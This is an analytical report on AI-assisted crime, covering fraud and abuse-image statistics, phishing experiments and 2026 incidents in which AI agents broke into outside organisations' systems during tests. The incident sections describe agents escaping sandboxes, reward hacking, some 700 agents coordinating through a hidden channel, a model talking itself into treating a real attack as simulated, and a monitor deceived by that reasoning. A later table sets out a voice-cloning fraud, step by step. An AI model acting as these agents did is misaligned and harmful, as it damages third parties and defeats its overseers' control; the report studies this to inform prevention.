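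The FBI has begun to count complaints with some connection to AI. Its report for 2025 lists more than 22,000, with losses of about 893 million dollars, or roughly 4 per cent of the nearly 21 billion dollars that victims reported losing in all. The AI figures are probably too low, because victims seldom recognise AI.

Child sexual abuse material is the clearest case of growth, as the Internet Watch Foundation's count of AI-made videos shows, but figures labelled as AI-related can still be misleading. The American clearing house for reports of this material received about 67,000 connected with generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images while scanning material collected to train its AI models. The increase therefore doesn't mean that criminals made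 a million new images with AI.

### What offenders say and send

The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre keeps an archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums, where criminals discuss their tools with each other. Many of the posts are older than ChatGPT. In a 2026 study that used the archive, Jack Hughes, Ben Collier and Daniel Thomas found plenty of talk about AI but little sign that it had turned unskilled people into capable hackers. Offenders used it most for work they had already automated, such as running social media bots. The security company Sophos had found even less interest in 2023. Two of the four forums it examined had about 100 posts on AI, compared with about 1,000 on cryptocurrency over the same period, and many of those who discussed AI thought it was overrated or feared a trap.

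These studies may miss the offenders who gain most from AI, because forums attract beginners and boasters while the most skilled groups talk in private. But they do cover beginners, the group police bodies worry about when they warn that AI lowers the barrier to entry. If AI were quickly turning beginners into experts, they would probably be saying so on the forums.

Researchers at Columbia University and the security company Barracuda examined malicious and unwanted emails that Barracuda's filters had caught from early 2022 to April 2025. They trained a detector on emails sent before ChatGPT's release, which they could assume people had written, and ran it on later ones. By April 2025, the detector classified 51 per cent of the spam as AI-written, but only 14 per cent of the business email compromise messages. The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes than those people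 wrote, but were no more urgent in tone. Senders seemed to be using AI mainly to polish their wording and try out variations.

AI is used in half of all spam but is linked to only 4 per cent of the losses in the FBI's figures. Both figures can be right, because most spam earns nothing. At least until the spring of 2025, AI was much rarer in the more lucrative kind of fraud, where a criminal studies one company and writes a few careful messages.

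### What experiments show

Only experiments can measure uplift directly, because the researcher decides who gets AI and keeps everything else the same. In late 2024 Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers, who had agreed to take part in a study but did not know its real subject. They divided the volunteers into four groups and recorded how many clicked on the link:

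| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular: a generic phishing email | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI, which also researched each target online | 54% |
| AI, with a person correcting its work | 56% |

How much AI adds depends on what it is compared with. AI more than quadrupled the click rate of the generic email but did no better than an expert, though with about 25 people in each group, the true rates could easily be 20 percentage points higher or lower. A novice who can now match an expert gains much more than a gang that already employs experts, which only saves time.

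AI may save phishing attackers a lot of time. In a 2023 IBM test on 1,600 employees of a healthcare company, the AI-written email took five minutes to produce and 11 per cent of recipients clicked, while the email from IBM's own specialists took about 16 hours and 14 per cent clicked. Heiding and colleagues calculated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable for an attacker with a large enough audience. Their estimate comes from a model of costs and income, not from observing real gangs, but unlike Interpol's figure of 4.5, it does concern profit.

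AI may add more to scams that rely on conversation than to email scams. In a study from the end of 2025, Gilad Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of romance scams, in which a fraudster builds a relationship online before asking for money. They estimated that 87 per cent of the work consists of scripted conversation that AI could take over. In a small trial, volunteers then chatted for a week with two partners, not knowing that one was a person and the other an AI system. When the partner made a harmless request, 46 per cent complied with the AI and 18 per cent with the human. The trial was too small to give a reliable rate, and the volunteers were not asked for their savings, but the AI did better than people at the slowest and most labour-intensive part of the fraud.

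All of these experiments used models much weaker than the newest ones, so they probably understate what a well-equipped offender can do today. But they may also overstate what offenders achieve in practice, because the researchers knew how to use the tools and did not have to find working telephone numbers, get past spam filters or launder money.

### What AI developers see

AI developers can read what criminals type into their systems, which police and academics cannot. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of malicious users since February 2024. It concluded that these users were mostly adding AI to old methods to work faster, and had not gained new abilities for attack. It also estimated that people used ChatGPT to check for scams up to three times as often as to commit them. Google had reached a similar conclusion in January 2025 about government-backed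 hackers, who used its Gemini model for research, translation and fixing code.

Anthropic described a case of greater uplift in August 2025. A seller in Britain offered ransomware on criminal forums for 400 to 1,200 dollars, and Anthropic judged that he could not have built the more difficult parts without its model, Claude. That suggests Claude gave the seller uplift, but it made less difference to his customers, who could already rent ransomware from groups like LockBit at similar prices. Interpol drew on the same Anthropic report for its claim that AI agents can run whole frauds by themselves.

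These accounts contain the best detail available on how criminals use AI, but a collection of cases cannot show how common such use is. A developer sees only the misuse it detects on its own service, so it misses criminals who run open models on their own computers, and it rarely learns whether a fraud succeeded. It also has conflicting interests, because it wants to look vigilant without making its product look dangerous. Its judgements go out of date quickly, since what was true of the models of early 2025 may not be true of those of late 2026.

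### Why the evidence disagrees

Most of this evidence suggests that many offenders use AI, that most of them use it to do familiar things faster, and that it has created a new kind of harm in abuse images. The disagreement is about scale. Experiments show very large savings in labour, but the fraud statistics show no matching rise in losses.

One explanation is that labour was not what limited most frauds. The money lost depends on several things at once:

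losses = attempts × share that succeed × average loss

AI clearly raises the number of attempts and, in some trials, the share that succeed. But a fraudster also has to collect the money, often through "mules", people who let criminals move stolen money through their bank accounts. If a gang has enough mules for only 100 payments a week, sending three times as many messages will not let it collect more. Extra messages also give banks and telephone companies more to detect, and may make the public more suspicious. If this is right, AI will add most to crimes that need no mules, such as making abuse images, and measures against money laundering will do more to reduce AI-assisted fraud than software that detects AI.

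Alternatively, the effect may be real but delayed. Criminals, like businesses, may need years to reorganise their work around a new tool, in which case the statistics for 2024 and 2025 would be a poor guide to 2027. The evidence is not yet good enough to show which explanation is right, which is a reason to improve it before the answer matters more.

### A measurement that would settle it

The cheapest improvement would be a standard entry in police fraud files recording whether investigators confirmed that AI was used, suspected it, looked and found no sign of it, or did not look. Without the last option, cases nobody had checked could be mistaken for cases without AI. Few forces could check every case, but they could check a random sample. If a country sampled 500 closed fraud cases and found AI in 60, it could estimate the share at 12 per cent, give or take three percentage points. Repeating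 this each year with the same definitions would show whether the share was growing. Europol's assessments cannot show this because they are based on the cases that reach it.

Counting crimes that involve AI does not measure how much AI adds to crime (its "uplift"), since a fraudster may use AI for something he could have done as well without it. Measuring uplift would take experiments like Heiding's, but with larger groups, comparing novices who have a current AI model with novices who have a search engine and an ordinary phishing kit. Researchers would count how many volunteers each group deceived. Europol's 2023 test of ChatGPT lacked this kind of comparison. Developers could help by publishing how many accounts they close for fraud, how they found them, and what a random sample of conversations contains, so that outsiders could judge how common the striking cases are.

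Interpol could start with its next African survey by asking each country how many of the last 100 cybercrime cases it closed had involved AI, and how many had been checked for it. It could then print the question beside the answers.

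## Whether there can be criminal harm without a criminal

A count of AI-assisted crimes covers only cases in which a person set out to break the law. In 2026 AI companies disclosed several cases in which nobody intended a crime, but an AI system broke into another organisation's computers or, in one case, sent the police a false tip about a murder. If such acts are crimes, police bodies already have a reason to treat AI as more than a criminal's tool, but if they are accidents, other authorities will do most of the work of preventing them.

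### Police forecasts of AI acting alone

The clearest police forecast of crime without a criminal is in Europol's 2025 assessment of organised crime, where Europol wrote that fully autonomous AI "could pave the way for entirely AI-controlled criminal networks". The sentence ends a paragraph on how criminals use AI to reach more victims with fewer people. Europol gave no source or example for it and did not say whether people would still set up such networks and profit from them.

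If people profited from criminal networks run by software, the networks would be ordinary gangs with very few members. If nobody profited, they would fall outside the EU's legal definition of a criminal organisation, which since 2008 has been a structured association of more than two people who act together to commit serious offences for gain.

The 2026 IOCTA again describes crimes with an offender. Europol writes that cybercriminals have begun to use AI agents that carry out entire criminal workflows "with little to no human involvement", which will let offenders distance themselves from their crimes. Someone still starts the agent and collects the money. Europol cites no case in that passage, and in the fraud chapter it calls agentic AI "a developing driver for crime", which suggests that fully automated crime was still rare.

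Interpol's claim that agents can run whole frauds rests on Anthropic's August 2025 report. The main case in that report also involved a human criminal, who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Claude helped decide which data to take and how much to demand, but the criminal had chosen extortion and given the instructions.

Courts will still have difficulty with offenders who keep their distance from what their AI agents do. Suppose a man gives an agent a list of email addresses, tells it to make as much money as it can and never checks how. The agent starts a fake charity appeal. A prosecutor would have to show that the man meant to defraud people, or at least knew what was happening, even though his only recorded instruction is lawful. Europol treats this kind of distance as a way for criminals to hide, but someone who was merely foolish could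 leave the same records.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

The best-known case of 2026 happened in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models got out of an environment that was supposed to be sealed and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, they were looking for the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to attack the company. As with the boat-racing program that circled for points, OpenAI had rewarded a score, and the models found an unwanted way to raise it.

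Anthropic then searched its own records and found similar cases. Its September 2026 assessment describes four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during testing. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini models had done the same at three companies.

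Each of these systems had an instruction to break into something, which could explain its behaviour, but an OpenAI agent in an Australian case had been given the ordinary office task of researching medical spending. On 19 June, the agent failed to get non-public data from one government body. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The agent was internal and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

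A mistaken belief about the internet connection does not explain every case either. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the model was deliberately given internet access.

Only the smallest case reached a police force directly. On 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One was a Philadelphia police page for information about unsolved murders. The model posed as someone who knew about a killing and submitted a tip. The tip was marked as spam, so no detective appears to have acted on it. If it had named a plausible suspect, officers might have questioned an innocent person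 or told a grieving family that they had a lead.

None of these agents was running a criminal enterprise. Anthropic found that its models pursued only the task they were given, did not coordinate with other agents and did not try to hide what they did. It also searched about 481 million transcripts, partly using Claude to review them, and found no other incident as serious as the four. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is now investigating the incidents with access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff. At OpenAI, agents did coordinate. According to a lawsuit that quotes the company's own account, about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel and about 700 joined the attack.

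### How police and prosecutors responded

Hugging Face contacted law enforcement when it first detected the intruder, according to Above the Law, an American legal news site. It knew then that an AI agent was responsible but not whose model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Sources told Reuters that OpenAI noticed what its agents had done only after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

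Hugging Face also struggled to investigate. It first tried to analyse the intruder's records with commercial AI models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. A police force using the same products could have the same problem.

KQED, a Californian broadcaster, reports that the FBI has not published any findings and that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement. The most visible official action came from Alabama, where the attorney general opened an investigation in August, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* adds that the attorney general's office ordered OpenAI to hand over information to see whether its safety controls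 had broken consumer protection law. He was treating the break-in as a possible failure of a business towards its customers. Lawyers and journalists who have followed the cases report no criminal charge against any company or employee.

Anthropic told Philadelphia police about the false tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Police officials met the company's representatives and called the delay unacceptable, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026), from the trade site Officer. Anthropic had also been slow to involve police in the earlier break-ins, or had not involved them at all. Its July account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), lists its testing partner, the affected organisations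 and the operators of a software registry among those it contacted, but does not mention the police.

The Australian government learned of the Medicare break-in from an email that OpenAI sent on 10 September, nearly three months after the event, to a mailbox for public reports of security weaknesses. Staff noticed it almost 36 hours later, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator knew. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found that procedures for malicious attacks were well designed and tested but did not suit this novel incident. Officials were unsure whether anything new had happened, so they were slow to consider what the incident meant beyond the damaged portal.

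Europol and Interpol have made no known public statement about any of these cases. Europol's last cybercrime assessment came out in April, before the disclosures, so its next one will better show whether it considers such cases part of its remit. Interpol published its African cybercrime assessment less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, which left it little time to respond.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that a foreign state that had deliberately done the same to Hugging Face would probably have faced an indictment or sanctions. His comparison is fair about the damage, but the intrusion in OpenAI's case was not deliberate, and hacking law depends on intent.

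### The missing guilty mind

Most crimes require both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness, according to Just Security, an American law and policy journal. The 2026 cases are difficult because an AI system performed the acts, but the law requires a person to have had the guilty state of mind.

| Law | What the defendant must intend or know | Where recklessness is enough |
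|---|---|---|
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Intentional access without authorisation | Damage that follows from intentional access |
| UK Computer Misuse Act 1990 | Intent to gain access, and knowledge that it is unauthorised | Impairing a computer, if the defendant knows the act is unauthorised |
| Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty that many national laws follow | Access "committed intentionally" | Nowhere |
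| Pennsylvania's law on false reports to police | Knowledge that one has no information about the offence | Nowhere |

Leonard Bailey, former head of the cybersecurity unit in the US Justice Department's computer crime section, told CyberScoop that he would not bring a hacking charge for these incidents under the current statute (*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, 2026). Prosecutors would have to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic knew the access was taking place.

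Some defence lawyers think the companies are more exposed than that. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, point to the American provision on reckless damage. They argue that a company takes a known risk when it switches off a capable model's safeguards, sets it to find weaknesses and leaves it a route to the internet. They cite Robert Morris, a student who released a self-copying program in 1988 that spread through university and government computers far faster than he expected. An appeal court upheld his conviction even though he had not meant to cause the damage.

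The Morris case supports their argument less than it first appears to. Morris intended his program to enter other people's computers, and the court held only that he could be convicted without also intending the harm. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, intended the models to stay inside the test. Recklessness about damage cannot replace intentional access, so a prosecutor would need to persuade a court that releasing the agents was itself a way of accessing Hugging Face.

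Repetition may change this. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, told CyberScoop that only the first company could plausibly say it had not known what its agents might do. Anthropic's figures support this argument more strongly for many test runs than for one. Its July review found three incidents in 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, or about one in 47,000. A manager who approved one more run could be almost certain that nothing would go wrong, but approving another 141,000 under the same conditions would carry about a 95 per cent chance of at least one more break-in.

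Under the Model Penal Code, a draft that has shaped the criminal law of many American states, people knowingly cause a result if they are practically certain that their conduct will cause it. On that standard, Kajunju's argument is much stronger against a whole testing programme than against a single test. But the companies have changed their tests since July, so a manager can no longer use the old rate to predict what will happen. Hacking laws also concern access to somebody's computer, not a statistical total.

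In June 2026 President Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritise enforcing the hacking law against anyone who uses AI to gain illegal access to a computer. The order does not fill the gap, because the access still has to be illegal. Mishcon de Reya sees a similar gap in Britain and asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can do serious harm online.

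Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested a way round the problem at a Senate hearing in September. He said the reports on the incident would read like a criminal indictment if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". American law holds companies guilty of crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and partly for the company's benefit, and the agents were certainly doing OpenAI's work. But that rule attributes the employee's guilty mind to the company, so a court would first have to find that an AI agent can have one. No court has yet decided how to measure intent when software causes the intrusion.

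Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an American non-profit, filed the first lawsuit, a civil one, against OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). The non-profit seeks no damages, only an order forbidding the company and its agents to enter computers without permission. The suit relies on California's anti-hacking law and on a state law that stops a company from defending itself by arguing that its AI acted on its own. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The ban on that defence helps the plaintiff, but California's main hacking offences still require the defendant to act knowingly.

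### Who could be guilty

*The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), by the criminal law professor Gabriel Hallevy, proposes three models for deciding who is guilty when an AI system does something that would be an offence if a person did it.

Under "perpetration via another", the AI is an innocent instrument, like a small child whom a burglar sends through a window, and whoever used it is guilty. This covers almost all the autonomous crime that police forecast, including fraud in which the fraudster's agent runs the whole scheme. But it requires a person who wanted the crime, so it doesn't cover the Hugging Face case. It is also harder to prove when instructions are vaguer, as with the man who asked his agent to make money.

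Under Hallevy's "natural probable consequence" model, people can be liable for an offence they did not intend but should have foreseen. If a man tells an AI agent to steal a company's customer list and it shuts down a hospital in the process, he could be liable for the shutdown too. A developer who planned no crime would be guilty only if the offence can be committed by negligence, and unauthorised access usually cannot. Legislators could change that, but they would then be criminally punishing engineers for a kind of mistake that the law usually handles through compensation or regulatory fines.

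The "direct liability" model treats the AI system itself as the offender. Hallevy argued that a system can meet the law's mental requirements if it takes in facts, processes them and acts towards an aim, whether or not it feels anything. This was largely speculation when he wrote, but Anthropic's experiments on the 2026 incidents come close to testing it.

During its attack, Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Early on, it had noted that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from points partway through the record and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the setting was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that were shown the same computer outputs without the rest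 of the record were much more likely to classify them as coming from a real system.

American courts call defendants "wilfully blind" if they think a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it, and the law treats this as knowledge. Mythos 5 fits the pattern in some respects, although there is no evidence that it deliberately avoided the truth. Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour looks more like an honest mistake. In its reasoning, the model identified the target as a real company but took the company to be part of the exercise, and it attacked much less often when researchers added hints that the attack was unauthorised.

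These results are also a reason not to treat a system's account of itself as evidence. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning referred to a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement, concluding that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed them to carry on. It also found that a monitoring program that read Mythos 5's reasoning would have accepted the claim that the setting was simulated. Police officers know not to rely on a suspect's explanation alone, but they have no established way of questioning a model.

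Even if a court could establish what a system knew, convicting it would achieve little. Hallevy proposed deleting the software as the equivalent of a death sentence and taking it out of use for a period as the equivalent of prison. Developers already retire old models for business reasons, and a company might prefer that its software be prosecuted instead of itself. It is also unclear what the court would sentence when 700 agents are running copies of a few models.

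*Artificial Intelligence Crime* (2020), by Thomas King, Nikita Aggarwal, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, reviews research on crimes that AI might commit or make possible. It identifies four problems for the law. Systems may behave in ways their designers did not plan, which the paper calls emergence. It may be unclear who is liable, the authorities may be unable to monitor systems that are fast and complex, and AI may influence people's minds in ways that lead to crime. The paper's best example of emergence is a trading program in a simulated market that learned by trial and error to move prices in its favour by placing orders it would not complete. Nobody had taught the program this form of market manipulation, for which people go to prison.

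Command responsibility, a doctrine from military law, has been added to Hallevy's models. It makes commanders answer for crimes they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent. The doctrine fits AI developers in one respect, since a company with complete records of its agents' actions has little excuse for not looking at them. But it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, so if an AI agent cannot be guilty, its developer has no crime to answer for. Emergence also gives developers an obvious defence, because they could not be expected to know about behaviour that surprised everyone. Mishcon de Reya expects that defence to weaken now that the Hugging Face case has drawn worldwide attention.

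A legislature can create offences that do not require a guilty mind. In England and Wales, the owner of a dog that is dangerously out of control commits an offence even without intending harm. The owner can be prosecuted even though the dog is not a criminal. An offence of letting an AI agent get out of control could work the same way, but careful companies could be convicted along with careless ones unless the law allowed a defence for taking proper precautions.

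### Agents that obey the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break important laws, such as the criminal law, even when the user orders it. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents so loyal that they will commit crimes for whoever controls them. They propose that the law place duties on agents without giving them rights or treating them as persons. A court could then find that an agent had broken the law without deciding whether it deserved punishment.

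This idea is attractive for police bodies because it covers both kinds of danger. An agent that refused to commit fraud would be useless to a fraudster, and one that refused to enter computers without permission would not have broken into Hugging Face. The idea would not help against criminals who run altered models on their own machines.

The usual objection to having AI agents follow the law is that law is vague and differs between countries, so an agent might refuse lawful requests or follow the wrong country's rules. The 2026 incidents suggest a more serious problem. Mythos 5 could already state that its plan would be wrong in the real world, but it went ahead because it reasoned that the world it was in was not real. Opus 4.7 treated an attack on a real company as authorised. Knowing the criminal law better would not have corrected either error. To follow the law reliably, an agent also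 has to get the facts right, including facts that would make it stop work.

Training may help with that. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic cautions that the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so the figures may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

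### A criminology for machines

In *A Criminology of Machines* (2025), the criminologist Gian Maria Campedelli argues that his field should stop treating AI only as a tool and study AI agents as actors, especially when many of them interact. He distinguishes harm done by systems that people deliberately set up to cause it from harm that emerges from agents' interactions without anyone planning it. He also asks whether theories of human crime will explain the behaviour of machines.

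His emphasis on groups of agents fits OpenAI's case, in which hundreds took part, better than Anthropic's, in which each agent worked alone. A criminologist of corporate harm would object that he should study the companies, which chose the tests, the safeguards and the reward for a high score, and that research on "deviant" agents could distract attention from those decisions. Engineers already study the same behaviour as misalignment, and they have the records, which criminologists mostly lack.

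Routine activity theory holds that a crime requires a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian. It is a good test of what criminology could contribute, because the 2026 cases appear to lack a motivated offender. The Medicare portal and Hugging Face's servers were suitable targets, since they held data that the agents' tasks made valuable, and nobody was watching the agents closely enough to act as a capable guardian.

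Routine activity theory can accommodate an AI agent as the offender. Marcus Felson, one of its founders, later preferred the term "likely offender", meaning anyone who might commit the act for any reason. An agent with a goal and the ability to break in fits that description. The theory never tried to explain offenders' motives, so it needs little change when the motive is to maximise a score.

The theory loses deterrence when it is applied to AI agents. A guardian often works by making a thief fear arrest, and an agent has no such fear, so the guardian has to stop it directly by blocking a connection or revoking a password. Later versions of the theory added "handlers", people such as parents who can restrain a particular offender. A developer is the obvious handler of its agents, but OpenAI did not know that its agents had got outside its systems.

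Situational crime prevention has mixed results when applied to AI agents. One of its methods is to remove excuses, for example with a clear notice that a car park is private. Anthropic's instructions never stated which systems were off limits. Hints that an attack was unauthorised restrained Opus 4.7, but similar evidence did little to restrain Mythos 5. Blocked offenders sometimes try elsewhere, and AI agents have done the same. The OpenAI agent turned to the Medicare portal after failing to get data from another body, and one of Anthropic's models, unable to reach its fictional target, looked through about 9,000 others. Human burglars often give up at a locked door because they are tired or afraid, but those reasons don't apply to an agent working on an unfinished task.

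### Evidence that would decide the matter

The legal question needs a ruling, and other judges and prosecutors will have one to work from if the Californian court decides whether OpenAI "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's computers through its agents. The court might instead dismiss the case because the non-profit was not the victim. The question would then stay open until a company that had suffered a break-in sued or a prosecutor brought a case despite the risk of losing.

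Whether a system knew what it was doing is a factual question that experiments can test. Researchers could restart the OpenAI, Meta and Google agents partway through their records, as Anthropic did, and vary one fact at a time, such as whether the target was real or whether its owner had consented. A court would have better grounds for punishing a developer if its agent carried on regardless of the evidence than if the agent stopped as soon as it had clear information. Outsiders should run the tests, since each company has an interest in the answer.

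Europol could test its forecast of AI-controlled criminal networks by defining what would count as one. Such a network would have to keep offending after people stopped directing it, and use the proceeds to keep itself running. In the 2026 incidents, by contrast, each agent was working on a task that a company or government institute had set. Investigators who trace the proceeds of a fraud normally reach a person's bank account or spending. If they found instead that the money had only paid for more computing power, and that nobody had access to the account, they would have a crime without a criminal. Police forces that trace money would probably be the first to see this, provided they had been told to record it.

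## Who should be made to prevent the harm

Even when nobody is guilty, somebody could usually have stopped the harm. Governments can threaten offenders with punishment, train likely victims, put duties on banks and online platforms, give police more staff or regulate AI developers. They cannot do all of these things equally well, so they need a way to choose. In 1970 the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. His rule is harder to apply to fraud, because several companies each handle a small part of the crime while the offender tries to get round them all.

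### A cloned voice, step by step

Criminologists handle this problem with a crime script, a list of the steps an offender has to complete. Derek Cornish introduced the idea in 1994 to support situational crime prevention, which aims to make particular offences harder or less rewarding. Researchers have since written scripts for telephone fraud. *An analysis of scam baiting calls* (2023) identifies the stages of phone scams from calls in which people pose as victims. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) uses a five-stage script drawn from real cases. In the second stage, a caller posing as a prosecutor's official claims that investigators found the victim's bank accounts at a crime scene.

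Suppose a fraudster targets a building firm with eight employees. He clones the owner's voice from a video on the firm's website, phones the bookkeeper and asks her to pay £48,000 to a new supplier that afternoon.

| Step | Who could block it | Measure | How the fraudster might adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a recording of the owner and the name of the person who pays the bills | The firm | Keep the names of accounts staff off the website | Phone the office and ask |
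| Clone the voice | The company that runs the cloning service | Make the speaker read out a random sentence first | Run free software on his own computer |
| Get a line that appears to be the owner's | Telephone companies | Block false caller numbers | Call through a messaging app |
| Persuade the bookkeeper | The firm | Phone the owner back on a known number | Call while the owner is on a flight |
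| Get the payment sent | The firm's bank | Hold a first payment to a new account | Coach the bookkeeper to reassure the bank |
| Move the money on | The receiving bank | Freeze accounts that money mules use | Use an account abroad |

Only the second step involves an AI developer. *AI versus AI in Financial Crimes and Detection* (2024) reports that a few seconds of recording are enough to clone a voice, and that some developers judged their tools too dangerous to release. But in March 2025 the American consumer group Consumer Reports found that four of six voice-cloning products asked users for little more than a ticked box confirming they had the right to copy a voice. Requiring the speaker to read a sentence live would be a much better check, but it would exclude people who want to recreate a voice they have lost through illness, and it would do nothing about free software.

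Marking AI-made audio has similar limits. Since 2 December 2026, even older generative systems on the EU market have had to put a machine-readable mark on their output (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The bookkeeper's telephone does not check for this mark. Bengio and colleagues also warned that skilled people can often remove such marks, a warning that the law firm Hogan Lovells highlighted for its business clients.

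At the fourth step, the bookkeeper could test the caller. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) proposes asking a suspicious caller to do something that voice models do badly, and treating a distorted answer as a sign of a fake. The test depends on the weaknesses of current models and on an employee being willing to test her boss. Calling him back on a number she already has works however good the clone is.

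Software could listen for signs of a scam on her behalf. *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (2026) tests whether programs can forecast where a scam call is heading. In one example, a fake customer service agent offers a coupon worth 100 yuan. One of the warning scores rises from 0.30 at the greeting to 0.99 when he asks the victim to follow a link, before he has mentioned payment. In another, the caller opens by saying that the victim's son is a hostage and the ransom is a million yuan. The software misses this scam because there was no build-up to forecast from. An urgent call in a boss's cloned voice would probably be more like the second example.

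The last two steps belong to the banks, and Britain has applied something close to Calabresi's rule to them. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to most people and very small firms that fraudsters trick into sending money, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. If the firm qualified, each bank would lose about £24,000, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for mules among its own customers. The refund requirement covers only payments within the United Kingdom, so a fraudster could ask for a transfer abroad, as the caller who imitated a chief executive in 2019 did when he asked for money to be sent to a Hungarian account.

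### Counting the offenders who find another way

The last column of the table matters as much as the others. A measure prevents only the frauds that its targets do not commit by some other route:

frauds prevented = attempts blocked × share of blocked offenders who give up

If the live-sentence check blocks 900 of 1,000 fraudsters, but 95 per cent of those blocked switch to free software, it prevents 45 frauds. If holding first payments blocks only 400, but half of those have no other way to collect the money, it prevents 200. On these invented figures, holding payments prevents more than four times as many frauds, despite blocking fewer people, because offenders have fewer alternatives.

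Real offenders appear to move between methods. UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, reported that cases in which victims sent money to a fraudster fell by 20 per cent in 2024. Fraudulent online card purchases rose by 22 per cent that year, partly because criminals tricked people into revealing the codes that authorise payments. Nobody has shown that the same fraudsters switched, but anyone who studied only one of these figures would miss that possibility. In an article for UNICRI's magazine, the research company Human Digital says that many viewers moved to unregulated sites after Britain made pornography sites check ages more strictly.

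There is therefore a strong case for giving banks and telephone companies the main duty to prevent this fraud, and a duty on AI developers would add little. That conclusion does not apply to all AI-assisted crime, because making abuse images requires no bank transfer, and the offender's choice of software is the most important step.

### The same exercise on an AI agent

Suppose a consultancy asks an AI agent to report what hospitals pay for hip implants. Published figures are incomplete, so the agent logs in to a hospital's supplier portal with a default password the hospital never changed, and copies the price lists along with a file of patients' names. Nobody at the consultancy wanted this. Several AI companies disclosed similar break-ins in 2026.

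| Step | Who could block it | Measure | How the agent might get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the task, a browser and some passwords | The consultancy | Supply only the accounts that the task needs | Find passwords in old files |
| Discover that the published figures are incomplete | The AI developer | Reward the agent in training for reporting a gap | Invent the missing figures |
| Look for another source | The consultancy and the developer | Limit it to approved websites and stop it after a refused login | Reach the portal through an approved site |
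| Log in | The hospital | Change the factory password | Try another hospital |
| Copy the files | The hospital | Raise an alarm at large downloads | Download them in small parts |
| Write the report | The consultancy | Require a source for every figure | Give a vague source |

Much of the method also applies to AI agents. A password protects the portal against an agent as well as a thief. Somebody who watches the agent's work can act as a guardian, and the consultancy can remove the opportunity by withholding access. The last column applies too, as the 2026 break-ins showed.

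Punishment cannot deter an agent that does not fear it, and arrest has no exact equivalent. The consultancy can cancel the agent's passwords, but hundreds of copies may be doing similar work elsewhere. There is also no mule's account to freeze, because the agent never collects any money. Deterrence still works on the companies, because they can lose money and their managers can lose their jobs.

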